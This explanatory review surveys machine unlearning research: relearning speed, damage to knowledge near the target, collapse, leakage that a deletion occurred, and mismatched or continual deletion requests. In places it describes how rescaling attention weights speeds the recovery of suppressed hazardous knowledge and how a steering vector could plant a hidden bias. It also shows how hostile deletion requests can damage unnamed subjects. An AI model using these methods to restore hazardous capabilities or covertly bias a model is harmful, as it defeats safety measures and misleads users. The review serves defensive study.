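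A small change to the example gives the opposite result. If the output is a × b times the input, the model outputs 0 both when a = 0 and b = 1 and when both are 0. Gradient descent again solves the task in one step from the first starting point, but it never moves from the second because both gradients are zero. Two models with the same outputs and the same lack of information can therefore differ in whether they learn at all.

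A similar trick works on real language models. An attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. If an attacker multiplies the query weights by 8 and divides the key weights by 8, the products stay the same, and so do the outputs. But each step of plain gradient descent now changes the key weights 64 times as much relative to their size, and the query weights a sixty-fourth as much.

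Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuning each version on WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates in each of three runs.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

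Their conclusion that the resistance reported for filtering was an artefact of how the weights were scaled is too strong. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, which a model can memorise, but the filtered model was still six points behind on held-out questions. With three runs and a spread of about five points, the true difference could be larger or smaller. The main comparison also sets a rescaled filtered model against an unscaled unfiltered one, although an attacker could rescale both. And 293 updates on test questions is a very different attack from 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The experiment does show that measured resistance can depend heavily on a change that takes an attacker almost no effort.

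Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge was removed. In a very small language model, Rosati and colleagues found that an unlearned version took about 252 steps to recover a task, while a version that had never learned the task took about 75. The version that had never learned the task was also worse at the task they meant to preserve. In one run, rescaling cut the unlearned model's recovery from 280 steps to 25.

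Removal still has value. If the weights contain nothing about a person's birthday, an attacker has to obtain the birthday elsewhere, however quickly the model then learns it. The one-weight model recovered so fast because its training data supplied a rule that covered every case, and there is no such rule for unrelated facts. Removal therefore protects private facts much better than it protects skills or general scientific understanding, which a model can rebuild from related knowledge.

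To guarantee slow relearning, a developer would have to limit how much progress an attack can make at every step. The developer would need to specify which weights the attacker may change, the training method and the step size, then bound how much those changes can move the model's answers towards the correct ones. The bound must hold throughout the attack, because the model's response to training changes as it learns. It must also hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can produce with little effort, including by rescaling.

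## What else does the model lose or start to do?

Unlearning often damages knowledge that the developer meant to keep, and the damage is usually worst for knowledge close to the target. The target's boundary is not always clear. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is supposed to have forgotten biological weapons and is asked whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is an ordinary medicine, but its active ingredient is botulinum toxin, which is also a potential weapon. The developer has to decide whether such a question belongs to the target before anyone can judge whether a bad answer is a success or collateral damage.

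### Harmless questions close to the target

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If the forget set described mixing chemicals for a bomb, for example, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then removed any question that the forget set could help answer.

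They applied three methods to Mistral-7B. The forget set was 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the retain set was TruthfulQA, an 817-question test of common misconceptions. One method, LLMU, combines gradient difference with training on irrelevant answers to the forget set's questions. For RMU, they used the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had already released. Another language model graded the written answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply.

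| Method | Adjacent questions graded 1 | Average grade, adjacent questions | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 7.26 → 3.45 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 75.2% | 7.26 → 2.26 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain loss | 31.7% | 7.26 → 3.66 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 7.85 → 4.50 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 58.5% → 57.4% |

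The original models never received a score of 1 on these questions. After gradient ascent, the model failed three-quarters of them, while its MMLU score fell by less than two percentage points.

Part of this contrast comes from the format. A model only has to choose an option on MMLU, whereas it has to write its answers to Ko and colleagues' questions. LLMU's score on MT-Bench, which grades written conversation, fell by 24 per cent, so standard benchmarks do detect some of the damage. The fairest comparison is between MT-Bench and the adjacent questions, because both grade writing on the same scale. RMU lost 0.30 points on MT-Bench and 3.35 on the adjacent questions, so its damage was concentrated near the target.

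The grades do not show whether the harmless knowledge is gone, because unlearning can suppress adjacent knowledge along with the target.

### Why adjacent knowledge suffers most

A language model uses many of the same internal features for related subjects. The features that represent "virus" help it answer questions about both weapons and vaccines, so disturbing them affects its answers to both.

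In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this overlap in image classifiers. They measured how "entangled" two sets of images are by dividing the spread of activations within each set by the distance between the sets. A high score means the forget set and the retain set largely overlap inside the model. They built forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high scores, and compared each unlearned model's accuracy with that of a retrained reference.

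Every method did worse on highly entangled sets than on less entangled ones. Methods that train the model to give forgotten images a wrong label did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because a model that learns to label a forgotten photograph as a truck will probably give the same label to a retained photograph that produces nearly the same activations.

Overlap also undermines the idea behind gradient ascent, which is that a model should do badly on whatever it has forgotten. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, point out that a retrained reference often does well on the forget set. They prove this for a forget set of n examples chosen at random. If A_test and A_forget are the reference's accuracy on new data and on the forget set, then for any gap ε

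P(|A_test − A_forget| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

If the reference gets 90 per cent of new examples right, it should get about 90 per cent of the forgotten ones right too. With 1,000 forgotten examples, the chance that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3 per cent. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set down to 20 per cent has therefore moved away from the reference. This result applies to untraining. A developer who wants concept unlearning wants low accuracy on the target, but still has to preserve accuracy on the retained examples that resemble it.

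Their simplest case has one weight, w, and examples that are all alike. Each example contributes a loss of e^(−w), which pushes w up, and a small penalty pulls w back towards zero. With a penalty of 0.05w², the original model minimises

e^(−w) + 0.05w²

which gives w ≈ 1.75. Retraining without some of the examples minimises exactly the same expression, because the loss is an average and the remaining examples are identical to the missing ones. The reference therefore also has w ≈ 1.75, and the right change is none at all. Gradient difference subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set:

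e^(−w) − e^(−w) + 0.05w²

The first two terms cancel, so w falls to 0 and the model no longer favours either answer. Unlearning some examples has also removed what the model learned from the others. Stopping early only limits the harm, because every step moves the model away from the reference.

Real examples are never all alike, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues extended the analysis to forget and retain examples that only partly resemble each other. They found that gradient difference still moved the wrong way for a range of overlaps and forget-set sizes.

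Developers often hope to repair such damage with further training on the retain set. Another of their examples shows why this can fail. A simple classifier has to separate 14 points on a line: five negative points at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. Its best solution gets 13 right and misclassifies the point at 3. Suppose the developer wants to remove two of the four points at 4. Retraining without them leaves the boundary where it was and gets 11 of the remaining 12 points right. In gradient difference, the two forgotten points at 4 cancel the two retained ones. The classifier then shifts its boundary to get the point at 3 right, and gets the two retained points at 4 wrong. This worse solution is a local minimum, where any small change increases the loss, so ordinary training on the retain set can leave the classifier stuck there.

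### How far the damage spreads

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured damage at different distances from the target. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately and tested each resulting model on passages from all ten subjects. Their main measure was perplexity, e raised to the average loss per token, which rises as text becomes harder for the model to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages.

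| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Su and colleagues found the same order of average perplexity in both models and with all three methods they tried. The damage weakened with distance but extended to other subjects. The pattern was less clear for accuracy, which fell only slightly more on the same subject than on other subjects. The model could also still answer more than half the questions about the forget set, so a large rise in perplexity evidently doesn't always mean an equally large loss of knowledge.

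Gradient ascent had no retain loss in this experiment, so it may show the damage at its worst. With NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, perplexity on the forget set rose to at most 1.65 times its original value. These methods did less damage, but they also seem to have forgotten less. To compare methods fairly, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

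damage ratio = log(perplexity rise on other text) ÷ log(perplexity rise on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the other text was unaffected, and 1 means it was damaged as much as the target. The averages in the table give ratios of about 0.78 for text on the same subject and 0.52 for text on other subjects. By this measure, passages on other subjects were damaged about half as much as the passages the model was supposed to forget.

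Su and colleagues then tried to predict the ratio before unlearning, so that a developer could reject a risky forget set or add retain data where needed. They described each pair of forget set and test set with 80 features, such as text length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning, and trained three standard statistical models on them. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average meanings, as measured by a separate language model, and test sets further from the forget set were damaged less.

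On a subject absent from the predictors' training data, the best of the three explained between 58 and 89 per cent of the variation, depending on the language model and the unlearning method. A developer might do worse, because they would have to choose a predictor without knowing which was best. For Qwen2.5-7B with gradient ascent, the best predictor explained 75 per cent of the variation and the worst explained 26 per cent.

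The paper is also inconsistent about how well the predictors rank risks, which is their intended use. The text gives a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on both language models, but a table gives 0.591 for UNDIAL on Llama, supposedly under the same test. Distance alone scored 0.597 in that table, so the other features added nothing there. They did raise the correlation from 0.426 to 0.541 for gradient ascent and from 0.353 to 0.557 for NPO. Similarity of subject is a useful warning sign, but how much better the full system is remains uncertain.

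Ko and colleagues searched for damage on topics unrelated to the forget set. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to write questions, with the highest reward for valid questions that the unlearned model answered with gibberish. They kept only the questions with the top reward, then removed duplicates and anything related to the forget set. On these questions, between 82.3 and 98.7 per cent of the unlearned models' answers received the lowest grade, compared with at most 1 per cent before unlearning.

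The 98.7 per cent in the paper's abstract comes from 75 questions that Ko and colleagues selected because the model failed them, so it is not an ordinary failure rate. The search shows that such questions exist, but not how often a user would come across one. For RMU, the questions it found were also similar in meaning to the adjacent ones, so they are weak evidence of damage far from the target.

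Ko and colleagues tried to repair the LLMU model by fine-tuning it on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised its average grade on the adjacent questions from 3.45 to 7.49, but made 10 per cent of its responses to the forget set harmful again. With a KL penalty towards the original model's answers, 90 per cent of those responses became harmful again. A new search still found many failures, especially after ordinary training, where 65.5 per cent of the newly found questions received a grade of 1.

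They also tried adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the start. The share of adjacent questions graded 1 went from 38.5 to 8.1 per cent after one round, then to 65.2 and 27.6 per cent after the next two. A developer who stopped after the first round would have reported a success. These swings suggest that the result depends heavily on which examples are in the retain set. They also fit the shared-features explanation, since protecting one group of questions changes which others are damaged.

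Unlearning may damage answers that resemble the forgotten ones in form, as well as those on related subjects. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of this for models that handle both images and text. The researchers extract patterns from the answers in the forget set, such as step-by-step solutions, and use them to write tasks on harmless topics. They then count refusals and grade the quality of the answers. A model that has learned to avoid step-by-step instructions because its forget set was full of them could fail when asked for a recipe, and a test limited to related subjects would miss this.

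### Why gradient ascent can break the whole model

The one-weight example also shows how a model collapses. Suppose the developer wants stronger forgetting and counts the forget loss twice. The method now minimises

e^(−w) − 2e^(−w) + 0.05w² = −e^(−w) + 0.05w²

This expression has no minimum. As w becomes more negative, e^(−w) grows much faster than the penalty, so the total keeps falling. The slope is 0.35 at the starting point of w = 1.75, 1 at w = 0 and 7.2 at w = −2, so each step is larger than the last.

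In a language model, the updates stay about the same size instead of growing, but they never stop because the forget loss has no upper limit. They keep changing weights that the model needs for grammar and other abilities. A retain loss counteracts this only for the kinds of text it includes.

Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues compared groups of 100 unlearned image classifiers with 100 retrained references. For most forget sets, nearly every choice of settings either left the model almost unchanged or badly damaged it. Some runs succeeded when the forget set was only ten randomly chosen images, but they needed the right step size and stopping time. A developer would need the retrained reference to find these.

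A narrower kind of breakdown occurs in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning can reveal information the model was meant to forget even if the answer does not, so some methods try to remove it from both. R²MU, for example, extends RMU by pushing the activations of reasoning steps about the target towards random vectors. It also trains the model on mathematical reasoning to preserve its general reasoning ability.

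*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) reports that this method caused "reasoning collapse" on 95 to 100 per cent of questions about the forgotten material, in a version of TOFU with reasoning added. In one example, the model responded to a question about a forgotten author with repeated fragments and never wrote the marker that ends its reasoning, so it never gave an answer. Because these failures were on questions about the forgotten material, they do not show that the model had lost its ability to reason about other things. Maccoby and Wang also have a competing method to promote, and nobody else appears to have repeated the measurement. Still, a model that keeps generating text until it is cut off wastes computing that the company running it has to pay for.

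Maccoby and Wang's own method does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning, and when it detects forgotten information, the system deletes that sentence and any text after it. The system then inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal as it continues. Maccoby and Wang report coherent refusals on every question about the forgotten authors. Like the prompt-based methods, though, this method can only suppress the information.

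### Harmless questions that contain the wrong words

Standard tests keep questions about the target separate from questions about everything else. Users do not. BLUR includes pairs of questions in a single prompt, one about forgotten material and one about something unrelated, to find out whether the model can still answer the second. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the unrelated question reappeared in the unlearned model's response, where 1 would mean all of it, in the same order. These are the scores after gradient ascent:

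| Forgotten subject | Unrelated question alone | Same question, paired with a forgotten one |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.311 | 0.142 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.234 | 0.056 |
| 200 famous people | 0.249 | 0.092 |

The other methods showed similar drops. In one example, the prompt combined a question about cloning part of a virus with one about Euler's theorem in number theory. The original model answered both. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, the model still gave a recognisable answer to the mathematics question when it was asked alone, though with a meaningless string of symbols scattered through it. When the virus question came first, the model produced the symbols and never answered the mathematics question.

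The table probably exaggerates the effect. Hu and colleagues did not report how the original model scores on paired questions, and it would probably score lower on those too. In the Euler example, the original model stated the theorem one way when asked about it alone and another way when asked both questions, which reduces the overlap even though neither answer came from an unlearned model. If response length is limited, answering two questions also leaves less room for each answer.

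Perplexity gives some independent support, at least for hazardous knowledge. Measured with the original model, responses after gradient ascent had a perplexity of 108 for unrelated questions alone and 574 for paired ones, compared with 1.4 and 2.1 for the original model's own responses. Even 108 is bad, since it means the unlearned model wrote very strange text about subjects it was supposed to keep.

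BLUR also tests the effect of single words by replacing one wrong option in MMLU multiple-choice questions with a term that is common in the forget set. For example, an abstract algebra question might have "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme, in place of a wrong number. The correct answer stays the same, and the new option should be easier to reject, yet RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent. Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points, and some scores went up. The paper suggests that these methods make the inserted terms unlikely, which helps the model to rule them out.

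RMU disrupts a model's activations on forget text, and the easiest way to recognise that text is often by its characteristic words. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares the result to a backdoor, an attack in which someone plants a trigger in the training data so that a model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. With RMU, the developer plants the trigger by accident. The model learns to associate words from the forget set with disrupted activations, and the usual retain set of Wikipedia articles contains too few of those words to prevent this.

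The proposed remedy is random noise augmentation. During unlearning, the developer adds a small amount of random noise to the activations of retain text while training the model to keep its normal output. This should make the model less sensitive to disturbances in general, including those that a trigger word causes. In one dimension, if a trigger shifts an activation by a random amount with standard deviation s, and the output changes by J for each unit of shift, then

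standard deviation of the change in output = |J| × s

With s = 0.1, a model with J = 5 has an output spread of 0.5, and reducing J to 1 reduces the spread to 0.1. The noise is meant to lower J, but it doesn't remove the association between the word and the disturbance.

The researchers report that this makes several unlearning methods more robust without weakening the forgetting. Their theory assumes that a trigger word causes a small, random shift centred on zero, which they support with a plot of the shifts along the two main directions of variation. The assumption does not fit RMU very well, because RMU pushes the activations a long way towards one fixed target. A word that triggers the full effect could cause a much larger and more consistent shift than the noise prepares the model for.

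### What replaces the old answer

An unlearning loss that only makes the old answer less likely doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or RMU often produce nonsense, while rejection-based methods and AltPO train the model to give a particular kind of replacement. Unlearned models may also invent facts, as one did about an author's parents in Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

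Invented facts don't necessarily mean that untraining has failed, because a retrained reference may also guess when asked about someone who wasn't in its training data. But if the person is real, a confident false statement about their family may be worse for them than the true one was. Hu and colleagues note that researchers have not settled what an unlearned model should do in this case. Refusing to answer would avoid inventing facts, but the model would then behave differently from the reference, which may invent them.

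The replacement can also change how the model behaves on other subjects. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this by replacing RMU's random vector with one that represents a concept. They found the direction for truthfulness by training a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones in the model's activations. During unlearning, they pushed the model's activations on hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts in that direction. For sentiment, they used the direction from negative to positive.

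| Zephyr-7B | Hazardous questions right | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% |
| Random direction | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% |
| Truthful direction | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% |

Unlearning with the truthful direction removed nearly as many correct answers to hazardous questions as unlearning with a random one, and it also made the model more accurate on questions about common misconceptions. That gain is partly a result on familiar data, because half of TruthfulQA was used to find the direction. More worryingly, unlearning a forget set about biology and hacking changed how the model classified ordinary opinions. The original model labelled 13.3 per cent of negative sentences as positive. This rose to 44.9 per cent with the positive direction, compared with 16.8 per cent with a random direction.

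A developer who uses a random vector is unlikely to cause such a shift by accident. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen uniformly at random is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given concept. The usual RMU vector isn't chosen this way, because all its components are positive, but the changes seen with a random direction were small, which suggests that this rarely matters. The risk is greater for methods that choose a meaningful target, such as a direction for refusal. A developer could also exploit the effect to give a model a hidden bias that MMLU would hardly reveal.

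### How unlearning can give itself away

A model's replacement answer can also reveal that it has undergone unlearning. In 2025, Hu and colleagues warned that a stock reply such as "I don't know" may leak information about the forgotten data, because a model retrained without that data would not reply that way.

Suppose a company removes one private person from a model that otherwise guesses when it doesn't recognise a name. Someone who asks about a hundred obscure people, including this one, gets 99 plausible guesses and one refusal. The refusal suggests that this person's data was in the training set, which is what membership inference is used to discover. It also suggests that somebody asked for the data's removal, which may be just as sensitive. Nonsense would be an even clearer sign of removal than a refusal. If a model treated with R²MU produces nonsense for at least 95 per cent of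 questions about a forgotten author, as Maccoby and Wang report, a few questions would be enough to identify that author. Trigger words could also reveal who was removed without a direct question, if adding a particular name to an unrelated problem ruins the answer.

To hide a deletion, the model has to treat the forgotten person exactly as it treats people it never learned about, whether it guesses or refuses to answer. A refusal does not reveal the deletion if the model also refuses to answer questions about those people. Refusal training on the forget set alone does not ensure this consistency.

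Keeping the unlearned subject secret matters much less when a developer removes hazardous knowledge, since the developer may announce the subject anyway. It matters more for a private person, because an attacker who can tell which names a model has unlearned knows which ones to target. If the information was only suppressed, the attacker may be able to recover it through relearning.

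## When does the deletion request itself cause the failure?

In most unlearning experiments, researchers know what the model learned and ask for exactly that to be removed. People who make real deletion requests usually can't see what the model has learned, so a method can carry out a request correctly and still leave private information in place, or damage knowledge that nobody wanted to lose. Later requests can also undo earlier deletions, and a hostile requester can choose deletions that will cause harm elsewhere.

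### Asking for too little or too much

In *Confess What You Know* (September 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested requests that do not match what the model knows. They trained Llama-2-7B on TOFU's invented authors, but included only ten questions and answers for each of 20 authors. They then used gradient ascent to carry out one of two requests. The narrow request covered five of the ten facts the model knew about each of these 20 authors. The broad request covered the same five and another five that the model had never seen. The table shows the probability that the model gave to the correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

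| Facts | Before | After narrow request | After broad request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| About real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

After the narrow request, the omitted facts had weakened only slightly more than facts about unrelated authors. If someone asks a company to delete their address but doesn't think to mention their employer, the model would probably keep naming the employer. A method built for untraining should leave that fact in place, but the person probably wanted concept unlearning.

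The gradients explain both results. One step of gradient ascent moves the weights by η·g_F, where g_F is the gradient of the loss on the forget set and η the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on any other set D then rises by

η·(g_F · g_D)

The product in brackets is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Kim and colleagues calculated it at every step. For the narrow request, the product was about the same for the omitted facts as for facts about other authors, so two facts about one person were no more closely connected in the weights than facts about two different people.

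The gradient for facts the model had never seen overlapped much more with the gradient for the other authors. According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because there is nothing specific to erase, so the update acts on features the model uses for every author. The size of the gradient probably makes this worse. For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. A known token with p = 0.995 gives a gradient of size 0.005, and an unknown one with p = 0.05 gives 0.95, 190 times as large. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest at first on the answers the model doesn't know. NPO does too, because its first step is the same as gradient ascent's.

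The damage from the broad request is much clearer in the probabilities than in what the model wrote. Word overlap with the correct answers about other invented authors was 0.609 after the broad request and 0.640 after the narrow one. The comparison also lacks a request that adds five known facts, so it can't show how much of the harm comes from the extra facts being unknown.

The proposed remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model five times for information about a person, giving only the name. GPT-4o splits the replies into single facts, and follow-up questions request missing details, such as the year a book came out. CONFS then tests each fact with five more prompts and drops those on which the model mostly contradicts itself. It keeps false statements that the model repeats consistently, because users would see those too.

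With gradient ascent on the full TOFU task, CONFS lowered the probability of the forgotten answers to 0.372 and left that of the retained answers at 0.621. A simpler forget set, which a language model wrote from free recall, did worse on both (0.540 and 0.527). This fits the diagnosis, since the model had not been taught 91 per cent of the facts in the simpler set, compared with 54 per cent for CONFS.

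If mismatch were the main cause of the damage, a forget set that perfectly matched what the model had learned should have done the least. But when Kim and colleagues used exactly those facts, the score for retained answers fell to 0.331, much lower than with CONFS. CONFS also finds only what questioning brings out, so information that appears once in a hundred samples, or only when the question leaves out the name, would probably never enter the forget set.

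### Conclusions that outlive their examples

A model may still infer a deleted fact even when the forget set includes every statement of it. Suppose a developer removes every statement that Anna is Ben's sister, but the model can still name Anna's parents and Ben's, who are the same couple. The model can then infer the relationship whenever someone asks.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that users can help bring removed knowledge back through the prompt. In their example, a model understands a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as something big and striped that gallops. If a developer removes the tiger perfectly, the model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat in the prompt and ask questions about it. Removing these simpler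 concepts as well would prevent this, but the model would then lose its knowledge of zebras.

If the developer's purpose was to stop the model from helping with a dangerous task, deletion fails to achieve it when the user supplies the missing information. This is not a failure of removal, because the information came from the user. A better unlearning method would not help, because the retrained reference has the same weakness.

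*UnUnlearning* is a conceptual argument without experiments. O'Brien and colleagues give it some support, because their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. In the tiger example, the model must also combine a description with what it already knows, so the problem should become more serious as models get better at reasoning.

How much this matters in practice depends on what information the user must supply. Anyone who can define a tiger already knows what one is, and gains only the model's help in reasoning about it. The danger is greatest when the missing information is easy to find and the rest is hard to work out. Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering the model's inputs and outputs, but they expect filters to be limited too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

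They leave privacy out of their argument. That is reasonable for a birthday, which a model cannot infer, but it can infer some other private facts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a developer who retrains a model without one person's data. A user then enters the person's address and demographic details, and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

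### What law and policy ask for

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" is now used for both removing training data and suppressing outputs, and that neither does everything people expect of it.

Removing training data does not control what a model produces. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still generate it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, the image generator CommonCanvas can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which included personal photographs from places such as Disney World. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, but it would also remove much of what the model needs to draw other things.

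Suppression leaves the data's influence in the model, so it would probably not satisfy a law that requires removal. It also can't apply copyright law's distinctions. American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which no formula can decide. They may also allow a parody that closely resembles the original. A filter that blocks Spider-Man has to recognise him, so the system as a whole keeps the information even if the model has lost it.

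Neither operation controls what people do with a harmless answer. A user who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one ordinary fact about a chemical reaction, and a model that answers chemistry students' questions will supply it.

Different legal complaints also require different operations. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, removing the data may be enough, even if the model can still infer things about them. If they object to what the public can see, suppression may be enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union took this approach to search engines in 2019, when it ruled that Google should hide certain results from users in member states but did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. When a company says its model has "unlearned" a person, a regulator therefore can't tell which duty the company has met.

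The best reply is that partial removal can still reduce risk, even though all this rules out a guarantee. Bogen and colleagues largely agree. They say removal can make unwanted outputs less likely, and they expect some courts and regulators to ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results.

A partial measure does much more to stop people who try once and give up than people who persist. Suppose a filter misses 10 per cent of harmful requests, and unlearning makes the model fail on 80 per cent of those. A single attempt now succeeds 2 per cent of the time instead of 10, but someone who can make a hundred independent attempts will probably still succeed at least once.

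This makes the reply stronger for hazardous knowledge than for private facts. Many people who might misuse a model lack the skill or patience to attack it, and stopping them is useful even if experts succeed. Stopping most people does less to protect a stalking victim's address, because the only threat may be a stalker who is determined enough to extract it.

### When requests keep coming

A company that offers deletion will have to handle many requests. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (August 2026), Shi, Xu and colleagues tested an image classifier on dozens of deletion requests in a row. Their main experiments used a VGG-16 network trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. In one version, each request covered a random 1 per cent of the training images, and in the other, a whole class.

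When the requests were to delete random images, all five methods tested became less effective as requests accumulated. On the last request, the model's accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget was on average about 33.2 per cent higher than when the same method handled that request alone.

It is unclear how much of this is a failure. Shi and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better forgetting, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' result implies that accuracy on randomly chosen images can fall too low. If that happens on the first request, higher accuracy on a later request might be closer to the retrained reference.

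The results for whole classes are easier to interpret, because a model that never learned a class label can't predict it, so the correct accuracy on a removed class is zero. Most methods got close to zero when they removed a single class. But over a long series of removals, three methods left more and more of each new class recognisable: fine-tuning on the retain set, NegGrad+ (a form of gradient difference), and MUNBa, which balances the gradients for forgetting and retaining.

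The other two methods, random labelling and SalUn, continued to remove new classes fairly well, but the model started to recognise previously removed classes again. Random labelling trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, and SalUn does the same while changing only the most relevant weights. With SalUn, most of the classes removed in requests 35 to 60 were forgotten well at the time but later became recognisable again, without any attack on the model. The detailed record of these returns comes from one run.

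The contents of the retain set also matter. The paper defines this failure as a return without further exposure to the forgotten images, but its formal set-up excludes only the current request's images from the retain set. If the retain set included images from earlier requests, training on them again would explain their return. Even a retain set without any of the forgotten images might cause the failure, since training on retain data alone has restored forgotten answers in language models.

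Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they derive for linear models and for networks that behave almost linearly. Suppose successive forget sets all push the weights along some shared direction, and that along it the push to forget exceeds the pull to retain by at least a fraction ρ each time. After t requests, any component of the weights in that direction would have grown by a factor of at least

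(1 + ρ)^t

unless something opposed it. With ρ = 0.05, sixty requests would multiply it almost nineteenfold. A model that still works must have avoided this growth. Either the method has stopped moving the weights in the shared direction, in which case new requests have little effect, or it has moved them back, in which case old deletions come undone.

The measurements are partly consistent with this. As forgetting got worse, the updates became smaller, and a shrinking share of each lay along the main shared direction. Around the classes that came back, the updates switched between pushing forwards and backwards. However, the researchers calculated the shared direction from the updates themselves, so the large early updates would have influenced it most, and later ones might match it less for that reason alone.

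The theory also assumes a forget loss that can increase without limit. Random labelling and SalUn don't have one, because training on a wrong label stops once the model has learned it. The proof therefore doesn't cover the two methods that best demonstrate the return of old deletions.

The experiments covered only image classifiers, and nobody has yet shown that language models fail in the same way. But because of this finding, a company that verifies each deletion only once should test old deletions again after each new one. It could also collect deletion requests and periodically retrain the model without any of the deleted data, if it can afford to.

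### Requests that damage something they do not name

Removing one subject can harm the model's knowledge of others. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (November 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this by requesting the removal of subjects that anyone may ask to have removed, which can damage the model's knowledge of a subject that appears in none of the requests. The provider confirms that the named subjects are gone and reports success.

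They attribute this to superposition. A neural network has to represent far more things than it has dimensions, so it uses overlapping directions for them. Two things that seem unrelated to a person may therefore overlap inside the model, and an update that disturbs one then also disturbs the other.

They tested gradient ascent and NPO on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Another language model graded answers about each subject as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table gives the average grades for Llama with NPO. In each cell, the first number is for the original model, the second is after the hostile requests, and the third is after the defence described below.

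| Area under attack | Subjects never named | Subjects named in the requests | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 0.842 → 0.485 → 0.740 | 0.830 → 0.294 → 0.585 | 0.760 → 0.643 → 0.708 |
| Medical terms | 0.830 → 0.442 → 0.785 | 0.810 → 0.463 → 0.620 | 0.743 → 0.700 → 0.660 |
| Demographic groups | 0.850 → 0.314 → 0.751 | 0.787 → 0.367 → 0.460 | 0.743 → 0.660 → 0.622 |

For medical terms and demographic groups, the deletion requests did more damage to subjects they didn't name than to those they did. Several requests were aimed at each of these unnamed targets, which may be why their effects added up. Some of the damaged answers were obvious nonsense. When asked what Nintendo was, the model repeated one word over and over. Other answers were fluent but false, including one that described "women" as a thriller film.

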